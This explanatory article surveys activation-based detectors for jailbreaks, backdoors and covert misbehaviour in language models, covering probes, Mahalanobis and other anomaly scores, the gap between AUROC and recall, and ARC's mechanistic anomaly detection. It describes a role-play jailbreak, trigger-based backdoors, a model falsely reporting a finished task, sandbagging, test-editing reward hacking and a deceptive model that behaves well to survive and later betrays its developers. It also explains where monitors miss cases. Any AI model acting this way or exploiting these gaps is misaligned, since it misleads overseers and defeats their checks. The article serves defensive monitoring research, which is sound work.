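# Detecting jailbreaks, backdoors and covert misbehavior from unusual activations in language models

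## What does an activation detector look at, and what should it catch?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute internal numbers called activations as they process text. Activation monitoring uses these numbers to check on a model. A detector turns the activations for a conversation into a score, and a high score raises an alarm. The company running the model can then block the reply, send the conversation to a reviewer or keep a record of it.

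An activation detector should reveal when a model is not doing what its operators intend. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should reveal. Companies already use activations for this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. The next layer is a language model that acts as a reviewer. Research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, informed Google DeepMind's use of similar probes in public versions of Gemini to guard against people seeking help with cyberattacks.

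### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with two main parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect whether the surrounding words are about money or rivers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

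Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, and the next part works from the result. This running total is the residual stream, a way of describing these models that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum. With the normalization steps left out, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

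$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the token started with, $a_k$ is what the attention module in layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what the MLP in that layer added.

Every token has an activation vector at every layer, so a 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 16,000 vectors. Anyone building a detector has to choose which to use. Kramár and colleagues used every token's vector from a single layer in the middle of the model.

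The position of the token matters as well as the layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that in the usual design, attention at a given token draws only on that token and the ones before it. The vectors for the prompt are therefore complete before the model starts its answer. A detector that uses only those vectors has to predict misbehavior in the answer, and it needs the answer's vectors as well to follow the misbehavior as it happens.

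Single numbers in these vectors mostly don't have clear meanings such as "weapons" or "lying". Barez and colleagues describe how one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, while some concepts, including refusal, correspond at least in part to a direction in the space that the whole vector occupies. Detectors therefore generally treat the vector as a point in space and work with distances and directions. If a detector can recover information from the activations, that information is present, but the model may not be using it.

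Examining activations takes little extra computation because the model already produces them when it generates an answer, so running the detector adds only the detector's own arithmetic. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár and colleagues, whose best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared them with. Building the detector can still be expensive. The same team found that training on long prompts raised their training costs more than tenfold. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of a closed model don't have, though its developer does.

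### Jailbreaks, backdoors and covert misbehavior

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it is trained to refuse. For example, a message might tell the model to play an AI with no rules and then ask it, in that role, for instructions to make a weapon. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, including prompts with an odd string of characters at the end, requests in Zulu, requests broken into smaller parts, and persuasive rewordings.

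A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. The trigger can be a fixed phrase or a feature of the context that is harder to define, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) covers tests with both.

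Covert misbehavior is conduct that a model hides or does not disclose. In an example from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, the software call fails, and the assistant says it added the task. More serious forms include sending a user's data to a third party without saying so. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and reward hacking, in which it gets a good score without doing the task.

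Jailbreaks, backdoors and covert misbehavior differ in who causes them. A jailbreak comes from the user, and the model is unaltered. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, through the training data or the model's weights, and the person who later types the trigger may not know about it. Covert misbehavior can happen without an attacker.

Jailbreaks leave traces in different places from scheming and extreme sycophancy. In the jailbreak tests that Feng and colleagues built, the prompts differ from the training data. In their tests for the other two, the prompts are ordinary and only the model's response is unusual, so a detector that examined only prompts would have much less evidence to use.

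One detector might serve for several problems, which is much of the appeal of looking for unusual activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score computed from all of a model's layers. Its developers built it for backdoors, then tried it on jailbreaks with the same calibration procedure and threshold.

### Three kinds of monitor

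An anomaly detector needs only trusted examples, meaning inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally. Its builders record the model's activations on these inputs and fit a description of what is usual. They then use one of several formulas to score how far each new input departs from that description. They don't need examples of the misbehavior or even need to have anticipated it. However, the detector responds to anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. For this reason, Feng and colleagues included harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili in their benchmark.

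A probe needs labeled examples of the bad behavior as well as of the good. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, training finds a list of weights, $w$, with one weight for each number in the activation vector. The score for a text of $n$ tokens is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector for token $j$. Texts like the bad training examples should score high. What the probe will do with a kind of misbehavior absent from those examples is an open question each time.

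A text classifier needs only the text, not the activations, so an outside party can use it on a model whose internals are closed. The classifier may be a model trained on conversations that people or other models have labeled safe or unsafe, often called a guard model, or a general-purpose language model instructed to look for problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model to review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

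Published work does not keep to these distinctions, and often calls any monitoring of activations "anomaly detection". *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls its jailbreak detector an "anomaly detector", although the detector's inputs come from a module first trained on prompts built to vary in goal and framing. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, is a hybrid. Its last step is an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, but its features come from comparing each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the term for a method that does not depend on activation patterns.

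If a detector was built using malicious prompts, its success is weak evidence that it would catch a threat nobody foresaw. Below, "anomaly detector" means a detector fitted only to trusted examples, whatever its makers call it. Designs such as MTK are called mixed.

### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to run the detector on harmless inputs and pick the score that only a small share of them exceed. Feng and colleagues, for instance, describe a threshold that 1% of safe conversations would exceed. The false-alarm rate holds only for traffic that resembles those inputs, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated instructions usually flagged more of real users' harmless prompts than intended.

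Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

Papers often report a third figure, AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), it is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

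A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most jailbreaks at a strict threshold. Suppose someone tests one on 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts and ranks them all by score, highest first. The first 10 are jailbreaks, the next 60 are harmless prompts that happen to look odd, the next 90 are the other jailbreaks, and the last 940 are the remaining harmless prompts. The counts at three thresholds are as follows.

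| Threshold | Jailbreaks flagged (of 100) | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Medium | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| Low | 100 | 100% | 60 | 6% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most jailbreaks at an acceptable false-alarm rate. AUROC is the fraction of jailbreak-harmless pairs in which the jailbreak scores higher, and 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts make 100,000 pairs. If the top ten jailbreaks outscore all 1,000 harmless prompts and the other 90 outscore 940 each, the jailbreak scores higher in 10,000 + 84,600 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.946. But 60 harmless prompts score higher than those 90 jailbreaks, so a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, or 50, misses all 90.

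The example is invented, but real detectors can give similar results. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Meta's Llama-2 against a family of jailbreaks that end in an adversarial string of characters, AUROC was 0.942. Recall was only 11.4% with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, but it reached 100% once the false positive rate rose to 7.6%. Averages over many kinds of attack can mislead in the same way. On Llama-3, MTK's mean AUROC across the twelve families was 0.962, but mean recall was 74.2% with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate and 17.4% with it set for 1%.

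Monitors for AI agents show a milder version of the gap. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one data set, but its recall was 64.2% at a threshold set for 5% false positives, below the 80% the study had required. The activations still helped, since the combined monitor beat one that used only the observable signals.

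The gap arises because AUROC averages the detection rate over every false positive rate, including those no operator would accept. Harmless conversations far outnumber bad ones in ordinary use, so only low false positive rates are acceptable, and the detection rate at those levels makes up a small part of the average.

AUROC is a reasonable measure of whether activations separate two kinds of case at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses it as the main measure for that reason and leaves strict limits on false positives to later work. Its results bear on how models represent lies, and only indirectly on whether a lie detector would be usable.

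A poor AUROC can mislead too, if it averages results for different kinds of attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Its mean AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.574, little better than guessing. Yet at the 1% setting it flagged every jailbreak with the adversarial string, while MTK flagged none of them at the same setting.

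## How is an activation scored as unusual?

The developer of an anomaly detector has to choose which layers and tokens to record, how to describe the trusted activations, how to score departures from that description, how to combine scores across layers, and where to set the threshold. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that the developer may also have untrusted inputs, without knowing which are anomalous. If the developer knew, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

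### Layers, tokens and trusted inputs

No single layer suits every threat. When *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* scored layers one at a time, jailbreaks stood out most in the first few layers and most backdoors in the middle or later ones. The best layer for detecting backdoors ranged from 3 to 45, depending on the model and attack. Developers without examples of the threat can't run this comparison, so they have to guess a layer or use them all. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) chose one middle or later layer in each model before looking at any results.

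Detectors also differ in which tokens they score. The layerwise method scores the last token of the prompt, so it can block a reply before it starts. Chen, Kur and colleagues score the last token of the reply. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the activations through the whole reply, because the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless prompts at the end of the prompt and drifted away only as the model wrote. On Llama-2 the drift took more than 37 tokens to become serious, but on Vicuna it was almost immediate.

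The trusted set defines what counts as normal, and a detector can succeed for the wrong reason if that set is too uniform. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. With only Alice's easy questions in the trusted set, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

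A detector could do well on this test just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each role and put different names in the trusted and test sets. With the extra names, detection improved on only one task and became much worse on many.

A trusted set also has to match the detector's eventual use. The layerwise method needs only 200 trusted examples, but general instructions did not work as the trusted set for an email or coding assistant.

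### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest description of normal treats the trusted activations as one cloud of points. It has a mean, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to directions in which trusted activations vary less.

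Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation was 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance. For (1, 1), the squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 + 1 − 1.8)/0.19, or about 1.05, so the score is about 1.03. For (1, −1), it is (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19, or 20, so the score is about 4.47. Both 1 and −1 are ordinary values for each number, but the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together in the trusted data, so a high value of one with a low value of the other is rare.

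Mahalanobis distance misses any misbehavior whose activations fall inside the cloud, and it works badly if the trusted data form several clouds. If half the trusted set is code and half is poetry, the mean may lie in an empty gap between them, and an activation at that mean would score zero. The usual fix is a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several clouds instead of one. According to the layerwise study, the distance also responds to a shift in the activations but not to a wider scatter around the same center, which is the pattern expected from false statements that a model makes up.

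### Estimating the covariance in thousands of dimensions

The formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which is hard to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 200 trusted examples, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,897 directions, so the inverse doesn't exist. More examples improve the estimate slowly. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, 8,192 examples drawn from a normal distribution would still give estimates ranging from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix turns the lowest estimates into the largest weights, so the detector would exaggerate deviations in directions where the trusted examples happened to vary little.

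One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate $S$ with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates* (2026), which applies Mahalanobis distance to a different kind of anomaly, gives the common Ledoit–Wolf version. In $p$ dimensions it is

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{p}\,I$$

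where $\operatorname{tr}(S)/p$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and the data determine $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 0.5$ would change the scores from 1.03 and 4.47 to 1.17 and 1.91. The unusual point still stands out, but by less. Shrinkage can be heavy even for small problems. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which used six features and 150 examples at a time, $\lambda$ came out at 0.79 in one test.

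A developer can instead keep only the top principal components, the directions in which trusted activations vary most. Their variances are easier to estimate, but the score then ignores anomalies in all other directions. In the example, the top component runs through (1, 1), so the point (1, −1) would score zero. This is a risk for language models because the layerwise study found its clearest anomalies in dimensions where trusted activations varied little.

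A third option is a diagonal covariance, which keeps each number's variance and sets all correlations to zero. That leaves 4,096 quantities to estimate instead of 8.4 million. The detector can then flag a number that is too high or too low, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both score 1.41.

High dimension can hide a large shift in one direction, even when the covariance is known exactly. For normally distributed data in 4,096 dimensions, a typical trusted example has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An input shifted by five standard deviations in one direction would typically score about 64.2, well within the normal range. In 22 dimensions, the same shift would raise a typical score from about 4.7 to 6.9, roughly three standard deviations. Discarding directions that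 carry no information about the threat can therefore improve detection a lot, but those directions must be chosen without having seen the threat.

### Combining layers and setting the threshold

A detector that covers several layers has to combine their scores. The layerwise method uses a diagonal Mahalanobis distance to score the change in activation from each layer to the next. It rescales these scores to a common range, then applies Mahalanobis distance again, with shrinkage, to the full set. There are only 28 to 48 scores, one per layer, so their correlations are much easier to estimate than those between activation dimensions. Modest deviations in several layers can add up to a high total.

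Combining scores from different layers can help considerably. When Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to Llama 3.1, single layers averaged an AUROC of 0.867 on modular addition, while the combined score reached 0.964. Mallen and colleagues instead trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer on trusted questions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the combined list of probe outputs.

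To set a threshold, the layerwise method leaves out one trusted example at a time, refits the final step that combines the layers, and scores that example. Otherwise the example would score too low, because it would have helped define what is normal. The threshold is the score that 10% of the left-out examples exceed. In tests, the false positive rate was higher than 10%, at 12.5% to 15.7% for backdoors and 13% to 22% for jailbreaks. The paper attributes this to chance variation in a set of only 200 examples.

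A larger set of trusted examples would not solve the problem if those examples are easier than the inputs the detector will be used on. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector fitted on easy questions may score correct answers to hard ones as unusual. They report only AUROC and leave the choice of threshold to whoever weighs misses against false alarms.

### Neighbors, reconstruction and density

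The local outlier factor compares a new activation with its nearest trusted neighbors instead of with the overall mean. In simplified form, let $\rho(h)$ be the density around $h$, meaning 1 divided by the average distance from $h$ to its $k$ nearest trusted activations. The score is

$$\mathrm{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(h)} \frac{\rho(b)}{\rho(h)}$$

where $N_k(h)$ is the set of those neighbors. The full definition also puts a floor under very short distances to make the score more stable. A score near 1 means that $h$ is in about as crowded a place as its neighbors. If the neighbors are about 0.1 apart and $h$ is 1 away from them, it scores about 10. If they are about 1 apart, it scores about 1. This works for trusted data in several clouds of different sizes. It would miss an anomaly in a thinly populated part of the trusted data, where large distances are normal.

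An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it. Its developer trains it on trusted activations, and the score for a new one is the reconstruction error,

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(h)) \rVert$$

where Enc compresses and Dec rebuilds. Unfamiliar activations should come back distorted. But an autoencoder may also rebuild an extreme activation well if it lies in a familiar direction. In the two-number example, an autoencoder that kept only the top principal component would rebuild (10, 10) perfectly and give it an error of zero, although its Mahalanobis distance is about 10.3.

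A normalizing flow is a neural network whose steps can all be reversed. It is trained to convert trusted activations into a simple distribution whose probability density has a known formula. The density of a new activation is then the density of its converted version, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches space at that point. Activations with low density are scored as unusual. In principle, a flow can describe distributions of any shape, but it would miss anomalies that it places near the center of the simple distribution, where density is highest. In thousands of dimensions, hardly any trusted activations fall near the center, so an activation scored by density alone can seem very normal even though it resembles nothing in the trusted set.

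Another approach starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. In some of the models that Chen, Kur and colleagues studied, an activation of 4,096 numbers became a list of 16,384 feature values, of which about 100 were nonzero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Johnston and colleagues ran an SAE on the trusted set, noted which features were active, and scored each new input by how many other features it activated. This method doesn't require computing a covariance, and a reviewer can check which new features raised the score. It misses familiar features in an unusual combination or at an unusual strength, as well as anything for which the SAE has no feature. With a small trusted set, it would also count many harmless features that were not active in that set.

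### How much does the choice of score matter?

In Johnston and colleagues' tests, most of these scores performed about equally well. On Llama 3.1, mean AUROC was 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.762 for the local outlier factor and 0.737 for the count of new SAE features. The density from a normalizing flow did much worse, at 0.581. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the SAE count. This suggests that these three scores flag much the same inputs, in which case running several of them would add little.

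The task made a larger difference. On Llama 3.1, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.932 for addition and 0.528 for judging a text's sentiment. Detectors did well mostly where the average activations for the two sets of names were far apart relative to their spread, and no detector did well where those averages were very close.

Changing the score's input had more effect than changing its formula. Johnston and colleagues also built detectors on attributions, which estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer. The correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations fell to 0.60. Attribution detectors were worse overall, but in some cases they did modestly better than chance where activation detectors did not. Other scores that use different information come from a second matched model, small changes to the model's parameters, perplexity, or disagreement within an ensemble.

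Chen, Kur and colleagues found larger differences between scores when they tested detectors on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks. Two of their own methods use an SAE trained on safe activations. Both sort the safe examples into clusters and score a new input against the nearest cluster. They use only some of the SAE's features because safe activations within a cluster vary in few directions. On Llama-3, 22 principal components typically accounted for 90% of the variation within a cluster. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

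| Score | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error, adjusted for each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| SAE distance to the nearest cluster | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Deep SVDD, a network trained to map safe data close together | 0.491 | 6% |
| Probe trained on labeled unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

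The top four scores are almost level on AUROC, but at a 5% false positive rate the best finds 62% of the bad cases and the worst finds 47%. A Gaussian mixture on the original activations does about as well as the better SAE method, so the SAE is not essential. No score is best on every model. The probe has a large lead partly because the test drew its unsafe examples from the same sources as the probe's training data.

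Harmless but unfamiliar text caused many errors. The same team added everyday sentences to complete and ordinary requests for help, both of which were missing from the trusted set. The AUROC of the SAE distance then fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, so harmful inputs tended to score as *less* unusual than harmless ones.

### Contrastive scores

A contrastive score tries to separate harmful inputs from merely unfamiliar ones by using examples of both. Liu and colleagues fitted one cloud to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. For each token of a reply, their score is

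$$r(h) = d_B(h) - d_M(h)$$

where $d_B$ and $d_M$ are the squared Mahalanobis distances to the benign and malicious clouds. A high score means that the activation is far from the benign examples and close to the malicious ones. Harmless text on a new topic should be far from both, and the two distances then partly cancel.

The same cancellation can make the score miss a new kind of misbehavior. Suppose that the benign cloud is centered at (0, 0) and the malicious cloud at (4, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions and no correlation. A typical malicious input at (4, 0) scores 16 − 0 = 16, and the most typical benign input, at (0, 0), scores 0 − 16 = −16. An unforeseen kind of misbehavior at (0, 4) is as far from the benign center as the typical malicious input is, but it scores 16 − 32 = −16, the same as the most typical benign input. Whenever the two clouds have the same covariance,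 the squared terms cancel and the score becomes a linear probe. Liu and colleagues estimate a separate covariance for each cloud, so their score keeps some sensitivity to directions that a linear probe would ignore.

Liu and colleagues' method needs no labeled jailbreaks to build the malicious cloud, which comes from plain harmful instructions and so does not depend on the disguises that jailbreaks use. But they did use activations from jailbreaks to choose the eight layers that the detector monitors. To limit false alarms, the detector averages scores over recent tokens and over the eight layers, and raises an alarm only when the average stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row. A language model then reads the text and decides whether to stop the reply.

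A few labeled examples can greatly improve detection. Chen, Kur and colleagues used 1% of their unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data to adjust the scores within each cluster. This raised the AUROC of the SAE distance from at most 0.750 to at least 0.962 on every model. Like a contrastive score, though, the correction depends on which harms are in the labeled sample.

### Origins in image classifiers

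Many of these methods come from work on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean activation for each class and a single covariance shared by all classes, then scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They tested a classifier of animals and vehicles on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The distance at the final layer flagged 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a score based on the classifier's confidence. Combining distances from several layers flagged 91.5%. However, they weighted the layers by training a small classifier on validation samples, which a developer with only trusted data could not do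 in the same way. The method would also miss a strange picture whose activations fall close to the mean of any class.

Two other methods from 2018 look for backdoors in training data and need no trusted set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the training examples with a given label, subtract their mean activation, and find the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example's score is

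$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its activation and $\bar{R}$ is the mean. If an attacker has slipped in enough altered pictures, the difference between them and the clean ones creates much of the variation, and the altered pictures get the highest scores. The developer removes the top scorers and retrains the model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process code.

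Tran and colleagues proved that the method works when the squared distance between the clean and altered means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the altered share. This guarantee requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the examples are altered, and about 24 if 1% are. The method can still succeed with less separation. It would miss altered examples that are too few or too similar to clean ones to affect the main direction of variation. It also needs a group of examples, so it can't score a single prompt on arrival.

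*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. In one test, a network labels some pictures "speed limit" because they show speed limit signs, and others because they show a stop sign with a sticker that serves as the trigger. For each label, the method reduces the activations from the last hidden layer to fewer dimensions and splits them into two clusters. It produces two clusters even when there is no backdoor, so the developer then checks whether one is suspiciously small or the two are unusually well separated.

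The method fails when the two reasons produce similar activations. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), this happens with subtle triggers such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on triggers that nobody planted but that still work on a network. Sets of pictures with and without those triggers had overlapping separation scores, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the contaminated ones.

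## Why look for unusual computation rather than known harms?

A developer who can recognize a harm can collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it. That doesn't work if nobody has thought of the harm, or if the model's output looks good to everyone who checks it. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can write a correct program or edit the tests so that any program passes, and the company sees that all tests passed either way. Editing the tests is called measurement tampering, in which a model makes a measurement look good without achieving the outcome that the measurement is meant to track.

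Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to tell such cases apart by checking whether the model produced an output for the usual reason, which doesn't require anyone to recognize the output as bad. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2022. Paul Christiano set out the argument in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output doesn't reveal it.

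### A diamond in a vault

In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a security plan for which it predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. But the model would predict the same footage if it also predicted that a thief would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general risk as choosing actions whose predicted outcomes look good, with no way to tell which ones are good.

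The proposal starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. The developer looks for an explanation, based on the model's weights and these inputs, of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear. For instance, the model might represent light reflecting off an object that doesn't change. When a new input leads to the same prediction, the developer checks whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the light now reflects off a different object, so the explanation fails.

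The anomaly is therefore in how the model processes an input, regardless of how unusual the input itself is. Distance from a set of trusted activations is only a rough measure of this. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, Eric Neyman says this distance may fall short because some directions in the activations affect the model's behavior much more than others, and because what makes a case anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. ARC hopes instead to find the features that explain why the model does well on the trusted set, such as the product of three activations, and look for outliers in those.

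Christiano hoped that the method would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. His example is a model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts videos accurately in training to survive, then gives deliberately wrong answers once it is in use. Its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos during training, but with its strategy afterward. If a detector flagged this difference, the developer could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano warned that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the flagged case correctly.

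### Allowing for many reasons

A model may have many normal reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, and a little tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. In Christiano's simplest version there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ produces the prediction with probability $p_k$. The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that together they account for less than a small share, $\varepsilon$, of the safe-looking cases. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all of them:

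$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

For a new input $x$, let $w_k(x)$ be the share of the prediction that reason $k$ explains. The score is the smallest share that any plausibly good set explains,

$$\min_{S}\; \sum_{k \in S} w_k(x)$$

and a low score raises an alarm.

Suppose the diamond looks safe in 70% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 29.95% because the lock held, and in 0.05% because someone tampered with the cameras. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%. The reasons other than tampering account for 99.95% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set, and an input that looks safe only because of tampering scores 0. The reasons other than the lock account for only 70.05%, so every plausibly good set includes the lock, and an input that looks safe because the lock held scores 1.

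The same rule can flag good reasons if each of them is rare. With 1,000 equally common good reasons and $\varepsilon$ still at 0.1%, the developer could leave out any one of them, so an input that relied on only one reason would score 0. Christiano thought these false alarms were manageable, for example by making $\varepsilon$ smaller. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a list of a large model's reasons or a way to measure how much each contributes, and the calculation needs both.

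### Does the trusted set cover the normal reasons?

The trusted set has to include the ordinary good reasons for the model's behavior and leave out the bad ones. These requirements conflict because a broad sample of real use is more likely to include misconduct that nobody noticed, while a small, carefully checked set leaves out much of what the model does legitimately.

David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC and come to doubt its program, raised a version of this problem in 2025. A deceptive model might commit small, invisible acts of subversion throughout its training, so a serious betrayal later would not be entirely new. Christiano's $\varepsilon$ allows for some contamination, but only if it is rarer than the developer assumed.

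People can also check only some kinds of cases, so the trusted set may consist mostly of easy ones. Fabien Roger and colleagues built an early test of this problem in 2023. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the test used generated stories, each with questions, a "measurement" that could be wrong, and the true answer. The trusted set contained only cases where the measurement was known to be right, and the task was to detect false measurements in other cases. Roger's team tried to train models to predict the truth, whereas an anomaly detector leaves the model unchanged and flags its suspicious outputs.

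### Does a bad reason look different?

Matolcsi also questioned whether a deceptive model's betrayal would count as unusual. Such a model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power in the long run, and it betrays its developers later for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover pursuing a long-term goal, the betrayal counts as normal. A narrower definition would count the betrayal as unusual, but would also include many harmless changes in how the model works. Matolcsi argued that ARC had given no good reason to think any definition could separate betrayal from these harmless changes, though he didn't prove that none could.

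ARC often works on an easier problem in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one learn to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where they would disagree. The detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't run the slow one.

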